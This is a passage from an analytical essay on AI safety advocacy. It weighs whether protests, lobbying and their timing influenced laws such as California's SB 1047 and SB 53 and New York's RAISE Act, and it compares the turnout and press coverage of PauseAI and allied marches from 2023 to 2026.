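In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. It would have covered models that were expensive to train, whatever people used them for. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. He also said it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

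Parts of Newsom's veto message resemble what the bill's opponents had told him. On 15 August, eight Californian Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to him that methods for understanding AI risks were "still in their infancy", and that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation and deepfakes. Newsom's message described AI itself as in its infancy and praised other bills on misinformation and deepfakes. Zoe Lofgren, who led the House group, welcomed the veto and repeated her view that rules should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Newsom had asked for "empirical evidence and science". The letter may have influenced his office, or both may have been listening to the same companies.

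But Newsom rejected another main argument from opponents such as OpenAI and Lofgren, that the federal government should regulate AI instead of the states. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Many of the bill's supporters thought Newsom's reasons were a pretext. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among those supporters, argues that nobody on either side had wanted stricter rules for small models. It suggests that Newsom was returning favours to donors such as the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the campaign against his 2021 recall. The sources had just lost and were not neutral, but other reports support parts of their account. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, gave over $100,000 each to that campaign, according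 to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that fought the bill, hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist.

None of this proves that money decided the veto. In the same year, Newsom signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children despite the technology industry's opposition.

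Days before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom said it was a rare bill where the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He had recently stood backstage at a San Francisco conference while two leaders in the field argued about whether he should sign it. If he really was that undecided, late pressure could have worked, but it had to come from somebody who could get him on the phone, and the 4,000 callers reached his office's public line.

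In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. By September, supporters could not have fixed the threshold even if they had known that Newsom disliked it. If Newsom meant what he wrote, the campaign needed to talk to his staff earlier. Protests could have helped only if his real reasons were political.

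### Would a crowd in Sacramento have helped?

Newsom could already tell from polls that the bill was popular. A YouGov poll found that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported it. In another poll, whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. Protesters could still have shown him that some voters cared enough to travel to Sacramento.

It is unclear how many people would have come. Only about a dozen had protested outside OpenAI in San Francisco that May. A few dozen protesters at the Capitol would have been a much weaker signal than 4,000 phone calls.

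The unions that backed SB 1047 could have brought far more people, but Newsom was willing to disappoint unions. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, his office announced that he had vetoed a bill on autonomous trucks backed by the Teamsters, a powerful union of drivers and other workers. He had vetoed a similar truck bill the year before.

A protest by people who wanted to pause AI might also have hurt SB 1047. The investor Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", and the House Democrats had already called the risks hypothetical. The coalition of actors, unions and women's groups made the bill look like an ordinary consumer protection law. A crowd demanding a halt to frontier AI would have made Andreessen's description easier to believe.

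Overriding the veto would have taken 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The 30 senators who had voted for the final bill were enough, but the Assembly was six votes short. A campaign might have won those six votes, although legislators who are happy to pass a bill may not want a public fight with a governor from their own party.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked AI experts to help the state develop new safeguards. Wiener used their recommendations in his next bill, SB 53, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and would legally protect whistleblowers at leading AI companies. According to the Office of Governor Newsom's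 *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

Supporters again wrote to Newsom. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* describes a joint letter in which they argued that regulators had failed to act when social media emerged and should not repeat the mistake. There is no sign of a demonstration. The change in the bill explains the different result better than any change in the campaign, since SB 53 was largely about disclosure and drew on advice Newsom had requested.

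The 2024 campaign may still deserve some credit. Wiener said the debate over SB 1047 had "dramatically advanced" AI safety as an issue, and without that debate Newsom might not have convened the experts. If Wiener is right, supporters can lose a vote and still influence the next law. That would be a reason to hold a demonstration even when it is likely to fail, although any influence the 2024 campaign had seems to have come without one.

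New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not decide on it until December. The online forum post *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* encouraged people to phone her. On 12 December, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), New York parents urged her to sign the bill "as passed". Some of them had lost children to what they called the harms of chatbots and social media. Three days later the Tech Oversight Project published *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025).

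Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She had first proposed replacing the whole text with wording from California's weaker law. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. Supporters had asked for the original bill and got a compromise, much as they had in Sacramento in August 2024.

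The final push probably deserves little credit for the signature. On 8 December a prediction market put the chance that the bill would become law at 80%. If that was about right, the letter from bereaved parents and everything else that followed could have added at most 20 percentage points. The market did not measure how strong the law would be, which Hochul and the legislators were negotiating. The letter may have helped the legislators resist a full rewrite. Again, no street demonstration seems to have taken place.

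None of these three bills drew a notable demonstration, so they provide no evidence on whether demonstrations work. But they show that a legislature can pass an AI safety law, and a governor can sign it, without one.

### Congress and the override of state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have overridden state regulation of AI for ten years. ABC7 News' *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (2025) covered both the bill and a Stop AI protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices at about the same time. But the group's main demand was a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and it was Wiener who attacked the override, in an interview for the same report.

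The Senate voted to strike the provision, and Accountable Tech welcomed the decision on 1 July. The Stop AI protest deserves little or no credit, because it took place outside a company on the other side of the country from the senators and its main demand was about something else. It may have helped a little by giving a local broadcaster pictures for a story about legislation. The vote did not settle the matter, because President Trump signed an executive order in December aimed at overriding state AI laws.

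The timing of more recent protests for a ban on superintelligence has had little to do with the bills that would impose one. The House was in recess during the walkout of 20 October 2026, and the protesters outside OpenAI in November addressed Trump and Xi rather than Congress. Neither the United States nor Britain has enacted a ban, so the protests have not yet led to one.

### Brussels: a conference inside and a crowd outside

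The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in June 2023, and negotiators reached a deal that December. PauseAI's list of protests from May 2023 to February 2024 includes none aimed at either event. The closest was a protest on 23 May 2023, three weeks before the June vote, at what PauseAI describes as Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

PauseAI returned to Brussels on 23 February 2026. It held a conference inside the European Parliament in the morning, and then about 100 people demonstrated outside, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. The demonstration was planned for 3:30 to 4:30 p.m. in the Place du Luxembourg, two minutes' walk from the entrance. PauseAI planned to make a large black box the centrepiece, to represent AI systems that nobody can see into or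 control.

Several members of the Parliament (MEPs) were encouraging at the conference. Ondřej Kolář thanked PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, for sharing his worries and called AI "a great servant but a terrible master". Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, said loss of control was a real threat. Saskia Bricmont said political momentum was building towards a moratorium.

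The MEPs said all this before the demonstration began, so it can't have persuaded them. They had also chosen to attend a conference organised by PauseAI, and the group's report quotes only four of the Parliament's 720 members. The conference still gave campaigners a chance to talk to European lawmakers, and several attendees have since met their own MEPs. The hour-long demonstration in a square afterwards was unlikely to achieve as much.

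The protesters' demands were not up for a vote. According to PauseAI, the protesters wanted the EU to open negotiations on a global treaty to pause frontier AI, support strong international oversight and champion democratic control of the technology. The European Parliament can't open treaty negotiations. The Commission recommends them, member governments authorise them, and MEPs usually vote at the end. The Parliament was considering a Commission proposal from November 2025 to delay parts of the AI Act, but none of PauseAI's three demands was about it. The 100 protesters would have had a clearer target if they had asked MEPs to vote against a delay.

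PauseAI scheduled the event to end a weekend of training for organisers from around Europe, so many of the likely protesters were already in Brussels. That made it easier to gather a crowd, but it also makes the turnout of 100 a poor measure of how many Brussels residents would protest for a pause.

### Washington: meetings and a rally

PauseAI US used a similar format in Washington seven weeks later. Its conference, from 11 to 14 April 2026, combined lobbying training, meetings with congressional staff and a demonstration outside the Capitol on 13 April. The group had billed the demonstration as its largest yet. No head count appears to have been published, but its organising director, Felix De Simone, arranged meetings for at least 60 people, so the crowd was probably at least that big.

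Volunteers began by asking each office to support a global treaty and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. They could also make a more moderate request, support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill had been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. Volunteers who met members of that committee were to ask them to push for a vote, although no date had been set for a decision.

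One participant, who already favoured an international halt, thought the meetings had made some progress but found them hard to judge because congressional staff are polite to everybody. Staff asked him good questions, including how soon he expected dangerous AI, and two other volunteers left a meeting with a possible introduction to at least two more offices. But he met mostly staff. One representative had planned to attend a meeting but had to vote and could only stop by to say hello. Nobody at Senator Cory Booker's office was free to see his group, so they left with a contact for later. The representatives he lobbied were all Democrats, who had little influence over the Republican-controlled committees.

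He was more certain about what the demonstration had achieved. A few passers-by stopped to talk, but it attracted little other outside attention, and he suspected that people in Washington see too many protests to notice another. He thought it succeeded as a rally because it brought a large, visible group together and helped them see themselves as people who speak up. It was his first protest, and it made him more inclined to attend others.

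He enjoyed the weekend and described it favourably, which makes his doubts about outside attention more believable. If he is right, the meetings influenced Congress a little and the demonstration influenced the protesters. The effect on the protesters could matter later, because PauseAI US wants its volunteers to keep contacting the same offices. Another organiser at the conference described following up with his representative's office for weeks until he persuaded them.

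### Westminster

PauseAI UK has had some of its best results in Parliament without a protest outside. Sixty-three British politicians signed the August 2025 letter about Google DeepMind's broken promises. In October the chapter showed MPs and peers Michaël Trazzi's documentary about SB 1047, partly to prepare them for the lobbying they should expect if Britain introduced its own AI bill. In December it got a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber for MPs. The chapter had proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Several of the MPs who spoke had signed the letter.

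PauseAI UK's influence is clearer here than in any of the demonstrations. MPs discussed a subject because the group suggested it, and some used its words. But a Westminster Hall debate can't change the law. The group then sought something much smaller than a pause in AI development. It proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill, one of which would ensure that the UK AI Security Institute was told about cyberattacks that used AI in new ways.

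Protest may have contributed to the letter. PauseAI had demonstrated outside DeepMind about the same broken promises on 30 June, less than two months before it published the letter. The protest produced press coverage and may have given volunteers a concrete story to tell their MPs. But the complaint was easy to understand and well documented, so the politicians might have signed anyway. A few of them could settle the question by saying where they first heard about the complaint.

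### What a demonstration adds to lobbying

PauseAI US argues for both protesting and meeting with officials. If AI might kill everyone, an official may reasonably wonder "how come there aren't people in the streets?" A volunteer who describes a risk of extinction in a calm meeting is easier to believe if other people are acting as though the risk is real. On this view, a protest can make the volunteer more credible even if it doesn't persuade anyone by itself.

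This is plausible, but only if the official knows about the protest. The demonstration in Washington got little outside attention, and the one in Brussels came after the conference. Organisers could fix both problems fairly easily by protesting before the meetings, near the relevant offices, and showing staff a photograph or a local news report. Local offices would probably work best, since officials answer to their own voters.

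Demonstrations also help with recruitment. PauseAI US calls protests the core of its volunteer organising and local social life. Someone who won't write to a committee chair may come to a protest with a friend, and then agree to write. But conferences and dinners can also bring volunteers together, so this benefit isn't unique to protests.

Protests cost PauseAI US little money. Its plan for 2025 set aside $7,500 to $15,000 a year for events, compared with $260,000 for salaries. Events would take up about 3% to 5% of the total budget, which also includes running costs. But protests take a larger share of people's time. This matters most in the last days before a vote, when a volunteer who spends a day travelling to the capital could instead ask friends in undecided districts to phone their legislators.

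Protesting and lobbying can also interfere with each other. Lobbyists often have to ask for something modest, such as a vote on a testing bill, while protesters outside demand a halt. PauseAI US believes the stronger demand shifts the Overton window and so makes moderate laws easier to pass. But it could also make a moderate bill look like the first step towards a ban, which is how SB 1047's opponents would have liked people to see that bill. Connor Leahy, a campaigner who spoke at the Washington conference, advised volunteers to present an international agreement as obvious common sense, which is easier to do in an office meeting than at a protest.

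PauseAI US could test some of this by randomly choosing half of its local groups to hold a small demonstration at their representative's local office before asking for a meeting, while the other half only asked for the meeting. It could then compare how many representatives in each half agreed to meet volunteers in person, and how many later supported a bill. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups in April 2026 and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year, but even 75 would be too few to detect a small effect on support for a bill. If one in ten representatives would have supported the bill anyway and a demonstration doubled that share, about seven would support it in the half with demonstrations and about four in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A large difference in how many agreed to meet would be easier to detect.

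## Which protests drew more people and more press?

The largest known AI safety protests did not coincide with a summit or a vote. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google on 28 February 2026. On 21 November, protesters marched from the BBC to Downing Street. The Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS reported nearly 1,000 people (*Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*), but Anadolu Agency reported only "hundreds" (*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*). LaPresse reported hundreds at another London march on 5 December (*Londra, protesta contro l'IA*, 2026).

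Summit protests have been far smaller than the marches of 2026, but most took place when PauseAI was still tiny, so a direct comparison would be unfair. The largest known crowd at a summit protest in a single city was the 30 to 40 people who gathered in San Francisco before the Bletchley Park summit.

### Turnout and coverage, 2023 to 2026

The last column lists only coverage of that particular protest and is certainly incomplete. A dash means no count or coverage is known.

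| Date | Place | Type | Turnout | Source of the count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | Company-office | 2 | Foot, quoting Miller | – |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | Company-office | – | – | Politico, Euronews |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven cities | Summit | 30–40 in San Francisco | An attendee | Local press in London |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Summit | A small group | The Oxford Scientist | The Oxford Scientist |
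| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Company-office | – | – | Bloomberg, VentureBeat, ReadWrite |
| 13 May 2024 | Thirteen countries | Summit | About 20 in London, a dozen in San Francisco | Gordon, KQED | Time, KQED |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square, London | Summit | About 20 | Jones | Jones |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Company-office | A few dozen | Transformer | Islington Tribune, Briefly |
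| 23 February 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | Legislative | About 100 | PauseAI | – |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | Company-office | 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Transformer, Pull the Plug | MIT Technology Review, The Independent, The Wall Street Journal |
| 21 March 2026 | Three companies, San Francisco | Company-office | About 140 expected | Trazzi | Campbell |
| 13 April 2026 | The Capitol, Washington | Legislative | Probably at least 60 | Estimate from the number of volunteers with meetings | – |
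| 11 July 2026 | AI companies, San Francisco | Company-office | From over 100 to about 400 | Conflicting counts | Sloan's first-hand account |
| 15 or 16 September 2026 | Downing Street, London | Other | – | – | Westminster Extra, IBTimes UK |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 American cities and campuses | Legislative and company-office | About two dozen in San Francisco | KQED | KQED, Boston 25 News, News 12 Westchester |
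| 1 November 2026 | Brandenburg Gate, Berlin | Other | About 90 | PauseAI Deutschland | – |
| 14 November 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Company-office | About 150 | Press reports | Skai.gr |
| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Other | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | Anadolu Agency; Mills and CiudadCCS | The same three |
| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Other | Hundreds | LaPresse, Mills | The same two |

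In London, PauseAI protested around summits in 2024 and early 2025, at company offices in June 2025 and February 2026, and at Downing Street from September 2026. The group was growing throughout, so later protests were likely to draw more people whatever their target. Differences in average turnout between types of protest would therefore mostly reflect growth from 2024 to 2026.

Two protests in San Francisco allow a cleaner comparison, because both took place outside OpenAI, less than four weeks apart. About two dozen people came on Tuesday 20 October 2026 and about 150 on Saturday 14 November. The location can't explain the difference. The November protest had a decision point, the meeting between Trump and Xi, but it also had different organisers and fell on a weekend.

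The day of the week could matter a lot. Every protest in the table that clearly drew more than 100 people took place on a Saturday. Organisers can usually choose a Saturday for a march on a company or on Downing Street, but legislatures mostly vote on weekdays. Organisers can also hold a summit protest the weekend before the summit, but when PauseAI did this in London before the Paris summit, only about 20 people came.

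### King's Cross, February 2026

The February march began outside OpenAI's London office and briefly stopped traffic on a main road near King's Cross station. At each stop, a host warmed up the crowd before the guest speakers. Outside Meta, she asked whether the marchers trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" to each question.

In their speeches, PauseAI's leaders talked about human extinction, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, barely mentioned AI. Transformer found that many marchers were worried about data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because they thought AI was copying their work and replacing them.

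That week's biggest AI story was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, after which OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the supplier of AI for the American military's classified systems. The people Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it, though he had expected it to come up in every conversation. If they were typical, news of the dispute did little to raise turnout.

Estimates of the crowd ranged from 100 to "thousands". Evans (2026) put the crowd at the opening rally at 100 in a mocking Spectator column, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*. PauseAI reported more than 300 marchers in its press release that day, and Pull the Plug gave a figure of 500, which included the assembly afterwards. A media volunteer for Extinction Rebellion wrote that she had marched with "thousands of other people".

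Most of these figures are compatible, because some people miss the opening rally and others come only for the discussion and the free hot meal. "Thousands" is almost certainly wrong, since even the organisers claimed far fewer. The peak is the best figure for comparing protests, because a total for the day depends on what else the organisers put on. The peak is still uncertain, though. Joseph Miller wrote in reply to comments on *One year of PauseAI UK* that the crowd was too big to see all at once from where it stood, and that people came and went throughout.

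### San Francisco, July 2026

The counts for Stop the AI Race's second San Francisco march are harder to reconcile, ranging from over 100 to about 400. Michaël Trazzi had expected about 200 people from 13 groups. That is consistent with "over 100", since reporters often use that phrase for crowds they haven't counted carefully.

If 400 people came, the march was larger than the one in London in February and probably the largest AI safety protest until November. If only a little over 100 came, turnout was lower than Trazzi had expected for his first march, in March, which David Krueger called the largest AI safety protest in American history. It is therefore unclear whether Stop the AI Race's marches grew between March and July. Trazzi's estimate of 200 is probably the best guess, but he made it before the march, while trying to persuade people to come.

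### Three campaigns in a fortnight

PauseAI targeted a summit, a parliament and several companies within two weeks in February 2026. These protests allow a closer comparison, because AI and public opinion probably changed little in that time.

PauseAI ran its petition and email campaign for the New Delhi summit, which opened on 16 February. About 100 people demonstrated outside the European Parliament in Brussels on 23 February, and about 300 marched in London on 28 February. PauseAI UK organised the Brussels conference on behalf of PauseAI Global and co-organised the London march, so the same small team worked on both.

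At first sight, company offices drew three times as many people as a parliament. But Pull the Plug and PauseAI contributed equal numbers to the London march, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, which leaves about 150 from PauseAI. The remaining difference, 150 against 100, has several possible explanations:

- London has more PauseAI members than any other city.
- The march was on a Saturday, while the Brussels demonstration was on a Monday afternoon.
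- People could join the London march without attending anything else, whereas the Brussels crowd came largely from a training weekend.

The training weekend also boosted the Brussels turnout, so it is hard to say which protest did better after accounting for these advantages. The fortnight provides little evidence that people would rather protest against companies than lobby a parliament.

The email campaign is even harder to compare, because the known total counts emails rather than people, and marching takes most of a day, much longer than sending an email.

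### Growth, coalition and effort

Growth alone could also explain why later protests were larger. If turnout in London started with the 20 people who stood outside the technology ministry on 13 May 2024 and doubled every seven months, the rate Miller gives, the expected turnout after *t* months would be 20 × 2^(t/7).

| London protest | Target | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Technology ministry | 20 (starting point) | About 20 |
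| 9 February 2025 | British government | 48 | About 20 |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind | 77 | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | AI companies | 168 | 300, half from Pull the Plug |
| 21 November 2026 | British government | 400 | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |

The DeepMind protest drew fewer people than predicted, which is evidence against the idea that company offices attract unusually large crowds. The February 2026 march drew well over the predicted 168 people, but PauseAI's half of the crowd, about 150 people, was slightly below that figure. Growth and the presence of a second organisation are therefore enough to explain the turnout, without any extra appeal from the location.

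Miller thinks 150 is a slight underestimate of PauseAI's share, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people came for both groups. A slightly higher figure would be even closer to the prediction.

This test is partly circular, however, because Miller's doubling rate comes from the same protests. Growth from 20 people in May 2024 to 150 for PauseAI in February 2026 gives a doubling time of 7.4 months, so the prediction for February was almost bound to be about right. Using the full February crowd of 300 gives 5.5 months, so the estimated growth rate depends on whether one counts the rest of the coalition.

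Sign-ups could be a better test, since Miller says they count only PauseAI's supporters. He says they show a similar trend. But people sign up for particular protests, so a popular location could raise sign-ups too. Miller also told readers that he had not meant them to take the specific figure of seven months seriously. His main point was that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate.

Organisers' effort is another possible explanation. Miller called the small London protest before the Paris summit a "genuine anomaly" because he was busy at the time and put far less work into it than into other protests. He said attendance was always strongly correlated with the work spent on organising. If so, the turnout of 20 in Parliament Square may reflect Miller's limited time more than the appeal of summits.

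Types of protest are hard to compare because organisers presumably work hardest on the ones they think most promising. If they come to think that company offices are the best place to protest, they will put more effort into those marches, draw larger crowds and conclude that they were right. To separate the effect of location from that of effort, PauseAI UK could record how many hours volunteers spend on each protest. It could then toss a coin to choose between two equally accessible London destinations, and promote the march in the same way either way.

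### The marches to Downing Street

On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK marched from outside the BBC to the entrance to Downing Street. CiudadCCS reported that most of the marchers were young and that the organisers wanted an international treaty to temporarily halt the training of the most advanced models. One marcher cited the worldwide ban on ozone-damaging chemicals as a precedent, as PauseAI itself does.

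According to the newspaper, the march ended at Downing Street because the protesters wanted to ask the British government for a specific law on advanced AI. The newspaper also notes that just over half of British AI companies have their registered office in London, which helps explain why campaigners protest in the city. The BBC was presumably a convenient place to attract cameras.

Three government-related events had some bearing on the march's date. Trump and Xi had been due to meet two days earlier. Anadolu Agency notes that a parliamentary committee on human rights had called for an AI law and an independent regulator. In October, the House of Commons Library had pointed out that Britain still had no dedicated AI law. But none of the three reports of the march connects its date to a summit or a vote, or mentions Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence.

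The march belongs under "other" because it asked the government to begin a process rather than to make a decision already on the calendar. One could reasonably call it a legislative protest, since the marchers wanted a law. In that case, the largest known AI safety protest would be a legislative one, and the finding that company offices draw the biggest crowds would no longer hold.

The size of the November crowd is fairly uncertain. Mills and CiudadCCS both reported about 1,000 people, but they may have taken the number from the same source, possibly PauseAI itself. Anadolu reported "hundreds", which could mean any number up to 999. PauseAI UK aimed to at least double the February turnout, which meant about 600 people, and it probably met that target.

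Miller had estimated earlier in the year that perhaps 100 volunteers would fairly reliably join events when asked. If 1,000 people marched in November, at least nine out of ten came from outside that core, unless the core had grown. The September warnings are the most likely reason for the high turnout, which was about two and a half times what the seven-month trend predicts. This time, no second group of equal size could explain the difference.

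Pull the Plug's March Against The Machines followed the same route two weeks later, on 5 December. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group called on the government to "listen to the people and regulate AI" and offered marchers a choice of blocs, including climate, anti-racist, trade union and student ones. LaPresse reports that over 30 organisations took part, including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK and Women in Safe AI. They blamed AI for environmental damage, copyright violations, lost jobs and disinformation.

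This march also counts as "other", since it was aimed at the government but not at a particular decision. It was only partly an AI safety protest. The placards included "Stop AI before it stops us", but giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were at the front, and the main complaints were about harms that AI already causes.

The march closely followed a trigger event. Five days earlier, on 30 November, the prime minister told Parliament that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, and warned of a "tipping point", according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). The march also had far more partner organisations than February's, but it drew only hundreds, so it was probably no larger than PauseAI's march in November.

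This is weak evidence against the idea that coalitions reliably draw bigger crowds. In February the second group brought as many people as PauseAI, but an organisation can endorse a march without bringing many members. Some people may also have been unwilling to attend two Saturday marches in a fortnight, so the two London marches may have competed for the same supporters.

### Which protests reporters covered

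Small protests have sometimes drawn coverage from prominent outlets. PauseAI's early list of its media coverage links five articles to particular protests. Politico and Euronews covered the one at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023, and Bloomberg, VentureBeat and ReadWrite covered the one outside OpenAI in February 2024. None of the five is about Bletchley Park or the demonstrations held in several cities beforehand.

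PauseAI chose what to include, and other outlets mentioned the summit protests. Even so, the pattern makes sense, because reporters at a summit can write about AI without covering the protesters. At Bletchley Park they could write about the prime minister and delegations from 28 countries, while the protest outside OpenAI on an ordinary Monday was itself the news.

The protests before the Seoul summit are the best example of a summit helping protesters get press. The crowds were tiny, but Time and KQED covered them. Time's headline was about protesters "around the world", so the multi-city format probably helped, because small groups in thirteen countries are harder to ignore than a dozen people outside one office.

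But OpenAI also launched a model that day, which gave KQED a second reason to write about the company, so its article can't be attributed to the summit alone. The launch may have drawn attention away from the protest, or it may have made reporters who were already writing about OpenAI aware of the protest. Comparing this coverage with coverage in cities where OpenAI had no office would help settle the question.

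The February 2026 march got coverage in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal, a better set of outlets than any earlier protest in the table. It took place outside well-known companies, but it was also several times larger than any previous PauseAI protest. PauseAI put "largest ever AI safety protest" in the title of its press release, which gave journalists a reason to cover the march that didn't depend on a government or a company.

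Organisers made similar claims later in the year. PauseAI described the November march as its largest yet, according to Mills, and the December organisers called theirs one of the largest anti-AI demonstrations so far. A growing movement can claim a record at nearly every march until turnout falls, but reporters may lose interest in records sooner.

The known coverage of the November march comes from a Turkish news agency, a Venezuelan newspaper and a small website about AI. These outlets are less prominent than those in February, although perhaps three times as many people marched. The list is probably incomplete, since CiudadCCS quotes a marcher who had spoken to international media. But the known coverage does not support the idea that press attention grows in line with crowd size.

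### Whether the demand reached readers

News coverage is of limited use to PauseAI if readers don't learn what it wants. Some articles reported the demand accurately. CiudadCCS explained both the temporary halt and the treaty, and Mills described a moratorium that would last until developers had verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls.

Anadolu Agency reported that the November marchers wanted stricter rules, a much milder request than a pause. It also said that the February marchers had called on AI companies to stop their work on advanced AI, when PauseAI had asked the companies' chief executives to support a pause publicly. Anadolu's readers would have thought that the protesters wanted less from the government, and more from the companies, than they did.

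The February march went past company offices, but it also made demands of the British government. PauseAI complained that ministers had promised to make AI safety a priority but had produced no legislation, "not even a consultation". MLex, a regulatory news service, put the demands of government first in its summary, *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), listing binding citizens' assemblies, stronger safeguards and a global pause on frontier research.

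Coverage of the Downing Street protest in September focused on the danger. IBTimes UK put the 10% chance of extinction in its headline and reported that protesters wanted "tougher controls", but did not mention a pause in the headline or opening paragraph. It used a stock image rather than a photograph of the protest.

The number of outlets that cover a protest is a poor measure of its success. Evans's Spectator column on the February march reported a chant calling for regulation but mainly mocked the marchers. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) was openly hostile to September's protests in San Francisco, in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and put the word "protests" in quotation marks. Both articles would count as press coverage, but neither is likely to have persuaded many readers to support a pause.

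## What research on other movements says about timing

AI safety protests have been too few and too small to show when protesting works best, but there is more evidence from older, larger movements. Few researchers have compared similar protests held on different dates. Several have studied the stage at which legislators respond to a movement, and one group used the weather to measure the effect of larger crowds.

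### Early and late in the life of a bill

In *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005) studied American state bills to give women the vote. Suffragists got legislators to take up the issue, but once a bill came to a vote, the movement's tactics and organisation made less difference. King and colleagues argue that each stage of the legislative process has stricter rules and bigger consequences than the one before. The movement may run out of money and volunteers, and legislators who were happy to see a bill introduced may withdraw support when their votes could make it law.

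Another possible explanation is that bills usually reach a vote only if they already have a fair amount of support, so tactics can change less by then. Either way, campaigners have less to gain from a protest late in the process.

Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) found a similar pattern for the American environmental movement, which helped put its issues on Congress's agenda but had no direct effect on whether laws passed. More laws did pass when environmental issues were prominent on the agenda, so the movement may have influenced legislation indirectly. The one exception was that protest seemed to help laws pass when political conditions were closed to the movement, roughly meaning it had little access to power. That could describe Washington in late 2026, but the environmental movement was far larger than PauseAI is.

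Protests and expert advice may also be useful at different times. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* argues that rallies draw attention to overlooked issues, while testimony to Congress helps make sure a law would do what its supporters want. By the time SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, it already had Sacramento's attention, so a rally would have drawn little more.

Evidence from Belgium also suggests that protests can attract politicians' attention. In *The Complex Agenda-Setting Power of Protest*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart tracked 25 issues from 1993 to 2000 and found that demonstrations affected how much attention parliament and the government later gave an issue, and how much legislation dealt with it. The effects on parliament, the government and legislation differed.

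But attention doesn't guarantee the result protesters want. McAdam and Su, in *The War at Home*, compared protests against the Vietnam War with votes in Congress from 1965 to 1973. Large demonstrations appeared to speed up voting on the war but make pro-peace results less likely. Protests with violence or property damage appeared to slow voting but make pro-peace results more likely. These results are hard to interpret, because setbacks in the war could both prompt protests and change what Congress did. Still, they suggest that campaigners take a risk when they demand a quick vote before knowing how many legislators support them.

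Nyéki (2018), in *Does Hate Drive Out Hate?*, found instead that peaceful civil rights protests made members of the House vote more liberally, but only on civil rights, while violent protests made them vote more conservatively. He compared each congressional district with itself over time, so lasting differences between, say, Alabama and Massachusetts can't explain his results, though changes in local opinion at the same time as the protests might. The finding supports protesting where a legislator's own voters live, which may matter more than protesting on the day of the vote.

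### A well-timed protest that failed

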